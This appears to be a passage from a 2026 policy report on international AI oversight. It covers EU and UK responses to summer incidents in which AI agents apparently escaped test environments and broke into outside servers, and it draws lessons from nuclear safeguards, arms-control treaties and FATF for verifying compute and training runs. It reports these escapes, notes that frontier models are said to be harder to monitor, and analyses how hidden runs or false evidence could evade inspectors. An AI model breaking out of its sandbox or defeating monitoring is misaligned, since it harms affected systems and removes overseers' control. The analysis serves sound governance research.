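The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, a spokesman told Borak (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name them. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already talked closely with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore not have been in the first round. Among other things, the AI Office asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to Constantin.

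Virkkunen confirmed to a group of news agencies that both companies had received requests by 9 October, and said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests too, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two American companies over the hacks. The AI Office sent formal requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Virkkunen also spoke about the requests in Dublin that day, but the passages journalists quoted don't name either company or include this reason.

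In November the Commission asked the companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that a spokesperson said it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* counts two requests to each company and dates their replies to 24 November, but this small French site is the only source for those details.

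Bloomberg then reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, citing unnamed people who called the plans confidential. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced proceedings, and opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

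The EU has already got further than Australia, because two American developers answered its questions about tests they ran in the United States. But both had admitted the incidents before the Commission asked, and they risked a fine if they stayed silent. The Commission also cannot easily check their answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three research and campaign groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission expects to be able to evaluate models itself, including for cybersecurity, in 2027.

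### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The models escaped while their developers were testing them, so the developers can try to invoke the AI Act's exemption for work done before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined that agents would escape from tests.

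The developers' best argument is that none of the events that end the exemption took place. A company places a model on the market by making it available in the EU, and puts a system into service when someone first uses it for its intended purpose. An agent's break-in to a stranger's server meets neither definition. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a planned exercise with human participants and official approval, which hardly fits an accident. EU courts also expect a fine to have a clear legal basis, so any ambiguity in the text would help a company.

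A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of this. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said. But the official thinks the Act becomes enforceable once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU.

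The comparison explains why Europeans would want the Act to apply, but a model can affect a market without being offered for sale there. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to those that stem from a model's development. It would be odd for lawmakers to mention development if a developer could ignore those risks until release. The duties to notify the Commission and to evaluate the model also begin before release.

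Bloomberg's sources hinted at this argument when they said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the poor assessment would be the breach, regardless of where the agent went afterwards. The Commission could then act on a dangerous test even if it harmed nobody in Europe.

The developers can reply that "stem from development" describes where a risk comes from, not when the duty to deal with it begins. If someone corrupts a model's training data, for example, the risk arises during development but reaches users only after release. Read this way, Article 55 is compatible with the exemption, and early notification only gives the Commission advance notice of models.

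The text seems to favour the developers slightly if a model was unreleased, although EU courts also consider a law's purpose. The Commission would have a much easier case if one of the models was already on sale in the EU when it broke out, because the exemption covers only work done before release. Companies often keep testing models they already sell.

Both companies have signed the code of practice, as Punto Informatico points out. Breaking it may embarrass them, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. Other EU laws apply to research that the Act exempts, but computer crime laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent escaped by accident.

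### How Britain lost and regained early access

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release since the government set it up in 2023, but no law requires developers to provide them. Officials had reason to worry about this before September. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after discovering a way around their safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. By August, Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access.

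*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it. The model went first to vetted American organisations. In a letter to members of parliament, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not tested the model before launch and mentioned that OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Some British officials suspected that the US government was behind Anthropic's decision.

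On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, explaining that "they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

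Journalists disagree about how far the request explains Anthropic's decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban and says it led the company to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Business Standard reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That statement is consistent with LBC's account but does not prove it.

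It is also unclear when the policy began. The American official said it applied to every new frontier model, while Business Standard described it as a change. If it was already in force when the institute tested Astra, presumably either American agencies had finished with that model first or OpenAI went ahead anyway.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the companies immediately responded to questions, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to his lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When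 Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit. It is unclear whether the institute has since tested Mythos 5.1.

British diplomacy worked quickly. Less than three weeks passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, whereas the Commission took more than four months to get from its first conversations to considering formal proceedings. But Britain recovered its access because the White House changed its mind, which it could do again.

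### What happens when a developer refuses

On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents. Bot Mutiny relays this from Axios, which cited a person familiar with the investigation. The FTC was asking the same two companies about similar events, and American courts could enforce its demands.

| If the developer | European Commission | Britain's AI Security Institute | FTC |
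|---|---|---|---|
| withholds documents | It can fine the company | It can ask again or publish the refusal | It can ask a federal court to order the company to comply |
| withholds an unreleased model | It can demand access and fine a refusal, if the Act covers the model | It can wait for the release or ask ministers to lobby | It can demand records about the model, through a court if necessary |
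| keeps refusing | It can restrict the developer's models in the EU | It has no further power | The court can hold the company in contempt |
| has orders from Washington to refuse | It can still impose penalties, but the developer may prefer to pay | Ministers can negotiate with Washington | The problem is unlikely to arise |

The Commission has many more options than the British institute, but most of them depend on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. If the AI Office, rather than the institute, had asked for Mythos 5.1 in early September, Anthropic could have argued that the model was not yet on the EU market and that the testing exemption still applied. At the time, Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. For models that companies don't offer in Europe, the EU's position might be little better than Britain's. This matters for safety because a company may use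 its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

Britain could give its institute legal powers, and some British politicians want stricter regulation of American developers. A legal right to test models would let ministers penalise developers that refuse, but it wouldn't oblige the US government to let a model leave the country.

### Levers for countries that only use the models

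Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market as large as the EU's. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, call them "deployer states" because their businesses adapt and deploy models built by others. They argue that these countries should start with local firms. A hospital or bank that builds a product on an American model is subject to its own country's courts. Such firms also have their own reasons to want safer models, since they would like developers to share the liability when something goes wrong.

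Hacker and colleagues accept that rules for local firms can't remove dangers that arise in training. They think only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules abroad effectively. Other countries have to look for something on their territory that the developer needs.

**Local assets.** A country can collect a fine from assets a developer has there, such as bank accounts, offices or money owed by local customers. If an American developer has no such assets, the fine may be hard to collect, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. France fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that European privacy law applied to it, and European regulators have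 struggled to make it pay.

A local office also gives inspectors a place to search. In December 2025, the Commission carried out an unannounced inspection of the Chinese retailer Temu in Ireland under its rules on foreign subsidies. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission has taken the preliminary view that Temu did not cooperate properly. By contrast, a developer's authorised representative under the AI Act may have no assets to seize or records to search.

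**Cloud providers and app stores.** A government can order a data centre on its soil to stop running a model, or an app store to stop offering it, whoever made the model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Such a block does not need the developer's cooperation. But people can often still reach a service that runs abroad, and many of the cloud companies that would have to carry out such an order are American too.

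**Procurement.** Governments buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy a model unless its developer shares test results or reports incidents within a fixed time. For example, Australia could put a 72-hour reporting duty into its contracts with OpenAI and claim damages if the company broke it. This requires no authority over foreign territory because the company agrees to the terms. A small country's contracts may not be worth the trouble to a developer, and Hacker and colleagues think even pooled buying power might not work. They are more hopeful about technical standards, since international standards bodies usually give each country's member one vote.

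**Market bans.** Italy also provides the clearest case of an American AI developer giving way to a foreign regulator. In March 2023, the same authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. But these changes cost OpenAI little and concerned a product that Italians were already using. A ban gives a regulator much less leverage over how a company trains its next model.

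### The cost of trade retaliation

A government that uses these measures may face pressure from the developer's home state as well as from the developer. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could worsen relations. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

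Retaliation can cost far more than a fine brings in. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If the volume stayed the same, one extra percentage point of tariff would add

0.01 × €530 billion = €5.3 billion

in duties a year. That is more than four times the maximum fine of €1.2 billion on a developer with a turnover of €40 billion. American importers would bear part of the cost, and the Commission doesn't impose fines to make a profit. But the exporters who suffered would be carmakers and winegrowers with no connection to AI, and their governments would hear from them.

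The EU has not given in to American pressure so far. It fined large technology companies billions of euros in the last week of July 2026, just before its AI powers took effect, even though earlier fines on American firms had annoyed Trump, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. A country that sells much of its output to the United States and has no large bloc behind it would find it harder to resist.

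Washington can also withhold the technology, as it did in June. Virkkunen responded that Europe "represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). European companies and governments depend on software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a wider cut would hurt them badly. American firms would also lose a great deal of revenue, which makes a long cut less likely.

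### What would settle the question

The November replies show that the EU can get information from developers abroad when they have little reason to refuse. An order that a developer contests and then obeys would be much stronger evidence. For example, the AI Office might demand access to an unreleased model, and the developer might challenge the demand in the EU's General Court. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the developer would have to open the model to evaluators, persuade the judges to grant a suspension, or risk a fine. If it kept the model out of Europe instead, its decision would show how far the EU's reach depends on its market.

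The EU courts may not rule soon on models still in testing, because the Commission can settle a case by accepting a developer's commitments. A settlement might lead OpenAI and Anthropic to run safer tests, but the next developer could raise the same objection. If the courts ruled against the Commission, lawmakers would have to decide whether to amend the Act. Until they amended it, the EU would have little power over testing, the stage at which the summer's intrusions began.

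The next test of Britain's access will come when a developer finishes a model that the White House would prefer not to share at first.

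## Can neighbouring states inspect one another?

The European Commission can't easily check what OpenAI and Anthropic have told it about the summer's incidents. Governments handled a similar problem with nuclear material by letting in foreign inspectors. European inspectors have visited nuclear plants across what is now the EU since 1960, and Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's since 1992. After the Cold War, NATO members and the former Soviet bloc also opened their bases and airspace to one another. Russia has since left both treaties that allowed this, and the United States has left one.

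### Nuclear bookkeeping

Nuclear safeguards check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and they start with accounting. An operator divides its site into areas, records the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one, and regularly measures what is there. Inspectors then compare the records with the measurements. The invented figures below describe a small plant that handles plutonium.

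| | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200.0 |
| Plus receipts | 60.0 |
| Minus shipments | 50.0 |
| Expected closing stock | 210.0 |
| Measured closing stock | 208.5 |
| Unexplained difference | 1.5 |

A missing 1.5 kilograms doesn't prove theft. Some material sticks to pipes, and every measurement is slightly wrong. If the plant's measurements have a combined standard error of 1 kilogram, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. For a gap of 3 kilograms, the chance is about 0.3%, so inspectors would press much harder for an explanation. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

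Accounting alone is less useful in big plants. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take samples.

The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* describes "transit matching", in which a computer checks each declared shipment between accounting areas in the EU against the declared receipt at the other end. Anyone diverting nuclear material in transit would have to falsify both the sender's and the receiver's records.

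### Euratom's inspectors

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from 1958, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes its safeguards in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The six founding states accepted inspections for two reasons. They wanted American uranium, and the United States insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. They also saw inspections as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

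The inspectors work for the Commission, not for national governments. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), they have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material. The Commission must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. National officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay the work.

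If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. By comparison, if an AI developer refuses access to a model, the Commission's main response is a fine.

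In 2016, more than 130 inspectors carried out 1,167 inspections. Operators usually know about a visit in advance, because diverting material from a site such as a power reactor is technically difficult. Inspectors made 82 visits with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020 and 62 in 2021, both pandemic years.

The Commission can warn a company, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. Mildenstein lists eight sanctions, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and the other put the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration. The list may be short because operators mostly obey the rules, or because the Commission prefers to settle problems quietly.

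Euratom's powers don't cover material that a member state is processing for military use or has placed in a military establishment. This exemption now matters mainly for France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons. Euratom still covers France's civil material, whereas the IAEA can inspect only the sites that France has opened to it under a voluntary agreement. A regional body can therefore sometimes inspect more of a nuclear power's material than a global one can. A similar exemption would be harder for an AI inspectorate to apply, because armed forces use some of the same models as civilians.

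### Why the IAEA still does its own checks

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Western European countries would in effect be inspecting themselves. A 1973 agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons addressed this objection. Under the agreement, the IAEA must take account of Euratom's work and avoid needless duplication, but it must also make independent measurements.

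The IAEA and Euratom worked together badly at first. At plants with less sensitive uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, simply to watch them. At plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the joint teams were meant to save work but led to systematic duplication.

In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed that one person should do each job. They now share laboratories, equipment and training, and Euratom sends the IAEA monthly reports on changes in each country's stocks of nuclear material. Each body still decides which checks it needs and reaches its own conclusions. The IAEA has carried out some inspections in the EU without telling the European Commission beforehand.

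This division of labour would suit AI, where trained inspectors are scarce. A regional body could do most of the routine checks, and a wider body could repeat enough of them to notice if the regional one was too lenient with companies from its own region.

Neither Euratom nor the IAEA was originally designed to find secret plants. Euratom mainly checks what operators have declared and doesn't routinely look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA gained wider rights to look for such work through an additional protocol in 1997, after discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed how much a state could leave out of its declarations. Even so, in 2024 it could conclude for only 75 states that all their nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

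### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals. In the 1970s and early 1980s both had military governments, and each distrusted the other's nuclear programme. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had built in secret. Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium too. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons.

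Argentina and Brazil built political trust before they began inspecting each other. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, agreed in 1985 to cooperate on nuclear energy. Alfonsín showed Sarney around Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and the next year Sarney invited him to a Brazilian enrichment site. Their successors agreed on a common accounting system in 1990. In July 1991 the two governments signed the treaty that created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

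Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check each other's nuclear plants, so the inspectors come from the country with most to fear from a secret programme next door. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that they work in the two countries' nuclear industries and that the agency calls on them for particular missions rather than employing them full time. They know the technology well, but they might be lenient with colleagues who will soon be inspecting their own plants.

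Outside supervision guards against such leniency. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. It brought in IAEA inspectors, who draw their own conclusions and answer to a board that can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. ABACC and the IAEA inspect many sites together. In December 2025 they trained six inspectors each on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025). Their four-party committee met again on 3 November 2026.

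| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Days of work by inspectors | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil required more than twice as many inspector-days as Argentina, despite having half as many sites, mainly because inspectors were almost constantly at its Angra 2 power station between April and September while the operator moved used fuel into dry storage. ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. It reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025 with a pool of 98 inspectors. The scale is encouraging for small groups of states, since twelve senior staff, eleven assistants and about a hundred part-time inspectors can cover two national nuclear industries.

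Brazil has also shown that a state can admit inspectors and still protect secrets. In 2004 it refused to let the IAEA see the full centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende because, it said, they contained valuable Brazilian technology. The dispute ended with inspectors seeing the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, while panels still hid most of the rest. Inspectors could still measure how much uranium went in and came out.

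### Two European treaties that lost their main members

In 1990, 22 states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every year each state told the others how many it had and where. Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice to count the equipment themselves, and the host could not refuse.

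The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, in force from 2002, let more than thirty states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory. The host got 72 hours' notice and put its own people on board. The cameras could pick out details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, which was especially useful to countries without spy satellites.

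Neither treaty kept Russia and the United States.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia suspended its part in the conventional forces treaty |
| November 2011 | The United States and its allies stopped giving Russia data under that treaty |
| March 2015 | Russia left the treaty's consultative group |
| November 2020 | The United States left Open Skies |
| December 2021 | Russia left Open Skies |
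| November 2023 | Russia formally left the conventional forces treaty, and NATO members suspended it |

The dispute over the conventional forces treaty was political, since inspectors had been able to count tanks well enough. NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of the treaty until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia objected to NATO's expansion and to American missile defences. The United States left Open Skies after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions. No court could order a state to readmit inspectors, and the treaties' consultative bodies needed consensus to act, so each side responded to a breach mainly by withholding some of its own cooperation.

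Britain's departure from Euratom shows that monitoring can survive a political break. Britain left Euratom when it left the EU, and European inspectors lost their powers there at the end of 2020. Inspections continued because the British government had already set up a national inspectorate and signed new agreements with the IAEA. But Britain and the EU were allies, and both wanted nuclear trade to continue. ABACC has never been through a serious quarrel between Argentina and Brazil, so its unbroken record is little evidence of how it would cope with one.

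An AI agreement between the United States and China would look more like the European arms treaties than like Euratom. The two countries are military rivals and have no common court, and each would be tempted to suspend inspections in a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports. Inspections would probably last longer if both needed something from the arrangement, as Euratom's founders needed uranium. It would also help if a wider body could continue inspecting after the arrangement ended, as the IAEA did in Britain.

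### What inspectors could count in AI

AI development leaves plenty of physical evidence, but none of it measures danger as directly as kilograms of plutonium do.

| What inspectors could count | What they could measure | What a state or company could hide | What secret they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers, deliveries and the stock on site | Smuggled chips or an undeclared store | How much computing power a company or army has |
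| Data centres | Location, size, cooling and equipment | Small sites or computers in an ordinary factory | Layout and weak points in security |
| Power use | Electricity drawn over time | A modest training run among other work | When a company is training and how busy it is |
| Training runs | Records of chip use and saved versions of the model | A run split between sites or labelled as customer service | Training methods, data and perhaps the weights |
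| Cross-border model use | Who the customers are, how much they use and which model answers | Use through resellers or on the customer's own computers | What people and governments ask the model |

Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material because they are physical and come from few factories. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should end with 115,000. Inspectors who find only 114,000 can ask about the missing thousand. Unlike plutonium, chips can be counted exactly. To track chips, Belfield would start with a unique number for every advanced chip and a central registry, then add records of who holds each one and random audits. Transit matching could then catch discrepancies like the one between Malaysia's and China's customs figures for servers.

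Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised usage reports. The auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, an idea he takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The test protects the company's secrets because it shows only whether the chip is in use. But a chip serving ordinary customers could also respond late, so auditors would need a reliable record of what the chip was supposed to be doing to make use of the result.

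### How large a hidden run could be

A rough calculation shows how well random checks might work. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. To reach California's threshold for frontier models, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in 100 days, a developer would need

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips.

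With servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 40 megawatts, or around 3% of the power at Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's database. An inspector watching the electricity meter would probably not notice a difference that small, and satellite-based estimates are far too rough to detect it. Electricity data are much better for finding a large undeclared data centre.

Random checks do better. In a site with a million chips, the hidden run would use 2.9% of them. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the probability that they miss the run completely is

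0.971<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Getting such a good result for so little work depends on every chip accurately reporting what it is doing, which engineers can't yet guarantee against a determined state.

The number of checks needed also depends heavily on the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run that size would need only about 290 of the million chips for 100 days, and inspectors who checked 100 chips would miss it 97% of the time. To cut the risk of missing it to 5%, they would have to check more than 10,000 chips, which would be practical only if the checks were automatic.

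A capable model may also need less training than it used to. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues that developers can now get more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might take 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer uses more computing power when running the model. Other techniques, such as reusing parts of existing models, also reduce the training needed. Inspectors who look only for very large training runs could therefore miss a dangerous model.

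### Checking how models are used

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models after training, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies, for instance, can identify their customers and keep records. But none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could, for example, give false evidence about which model is running.

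That is a serious problem for neighbours who want to inspect each other, because each would be checking a state. But the ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

Cross-border use is also hard to monitor without intruding on privacy. Only a few large customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run, but millions of people and programs send requests to finished models. An inspector who could read those requests would learn a lot about foreign businesses and perhaps about their governments. Counting customers and requests would reveal less private information, but it wouldn't show what people were using the model for. Neither approach covers models that people download and run on their own computers.

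Mauricio Baker and colleagues were more optimistic in a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements. They describe six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that defeated one method might still get caught by another. But they warn that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them.

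All these methods would have done little about the incidents of summer 2026. An agent can break into a government portal using a tiny share of a data centre's chips, so an inspector would have to examine the test environment to see whether the agent could reach the internet and whether anyone reviewed the record of outgoing connections. Officials from another country could check this without seeing the weights or learning how the company trains its models. This would be much easier to negotiate than a full audit of computing power, and it would address a kind of harm that has already happened.

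### Why model weights are not like uranium

Nuclear accounting works because nobody can duplicate uranium. If someone steals a kilogram, the plant has a kilogram less, and a careful measurement may reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the same kind of accounting would show nothing missing.

Copying a model is also quick. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under fifteen minutes. Inspectors at nuclear sites can look for stray particles of nuclear material, and ABACC took 56 environmental samples to do so in 2024. Copying a file leaves no such trace in the building, although network records may show the transfer if nobody has altered them.

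Penalties also work differently for AI. Euratom can take nuclear material away from a company that breaks the rules. A government can order a developer to delete a model, but it can't be sure that no copy remains.

Inspectors can still use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's file. If a single weight changes, the code almost certainly changes too, so a matching code would show that the model a company runs is the one that another country tested. It would not show that the company has no other models. Most verification proposals therefore concentrate on chips, because anyone who wants to run a stolen copy of a large model for many users still needs a lot of them. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, so chip inspections protect better against new models than against copies of old ones.

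### A trial inspection

Two governments could test much of this without a treaty or a frontier developer. Britain and France both have publicly funded supercomputers with thousands of AI chips, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Jean Zay near Paris. Each country's inspectors could examine the other's machine, as under ABACC. The host would declare its chips and planned work, and on some days its staff would run an undeclared training job.

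The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how many errors they could accept. For example, to be 95% confident that the inspectors miss fewer than one hidden run in twenty, they would need to see the inspectors find 59 out of 59, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%. Finding twenty out of twenty would still be compatible with missing about one run in seven. The trial would also need many days with nothing hidden, to measure false alarms, because inspectors who raised them constantly would soon lose the host's cooperation. Afterwards, the host's specialists could question the inspectors to find out what secrets they had learned.

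Belfield's plan for an international agency puts trial inspections near the end, after the agency has begun to monitor compliance. Holding them early would make more sense, because they would measure the inspectors' error rate, which determines which rules a treaty can enforce. If inspectors reliably found training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not of 10<sup>24</sup>, for example, a ban at the lower level would depend largely on trust.

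A friendly trial can't show how well the methods would work against a government trying to cheat. To test that, the hosts would have to let a hostile team tamper with the chips and records, and later repeat the exercise at a commercial data centre in the United States. An American company would risk more than a public laboratory would, and the White House might well object.

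## Does peer pressure change what states do?

When Euratom's inspectors find a problem, they can turn to the European Commission and the EU's courts. An arrangement among AI authorities would probably have no similar bodies to enforce its findings. Two older regimes manage without a central enforcer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews how countries fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and port state control lets coastal countries check foreign ships.

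### How FATF reviews a country

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members and, according to Zerden (2022) in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a staff of 65 in Paris. Its 40 recommendations aren't legally binding, but nine regional bodies have also adopted them, so nearly every country has promised to follow them. The regional bodies review their own members by the same method, but FATF decides which countries to name in public.

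A review goes roughly like this:

1. The government assesses itself in a long questionnaire and sends in its laws as evidence.
2. Assessors, mostly officials on loan from other members, study the laws and then spend about two weeks in the country. They interview regulators, police, prosecutors and banks.
3. They rate the laws against each of the 40 recommendations. They separately rate the results in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.
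4. The government comments on the draft. A plenary meeting of all members debates it, can change ratings and adopts the final version, which FATF publishes.
5. The country reports back on what it has fixed. If its ratings were bad enough, it usually has a year to improve before FATF considers listing it.

In the fourth round of reviews, a country risked being listed if it received at least 20 failing ratings for its laws, or the lowest rating in at least six of the 11 areas of results. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) reports that banks and other users treat the two sets of ratings separately.

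Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates while FATF monitors them. In June 2026 the list had 22 countries, including Kenya, Vietnam, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Monaco, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF had just added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, as New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs noted in *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). A separate blacklist, which has included Iran and North Korea, is for countries that don't cooperate.

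### Why the grey list can be expensive

FATF asks members to take special measures against countries on the blacklist, but not against those on the grey list. Much of the penalty for grey-listed countries comes from banks. National laws require banks to examine risky customers more closely, and regulators fine those that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore want a simple way to tell which customers are risky, and the grey list gives them one.

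National regulators encourage this. In June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas urged the firms it supervises to consider the grey list in their risk assessments, while noting that FATF had not called for extra checks (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions*, 2026). Without any further vote, payments to a listed country may then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop doing business there.

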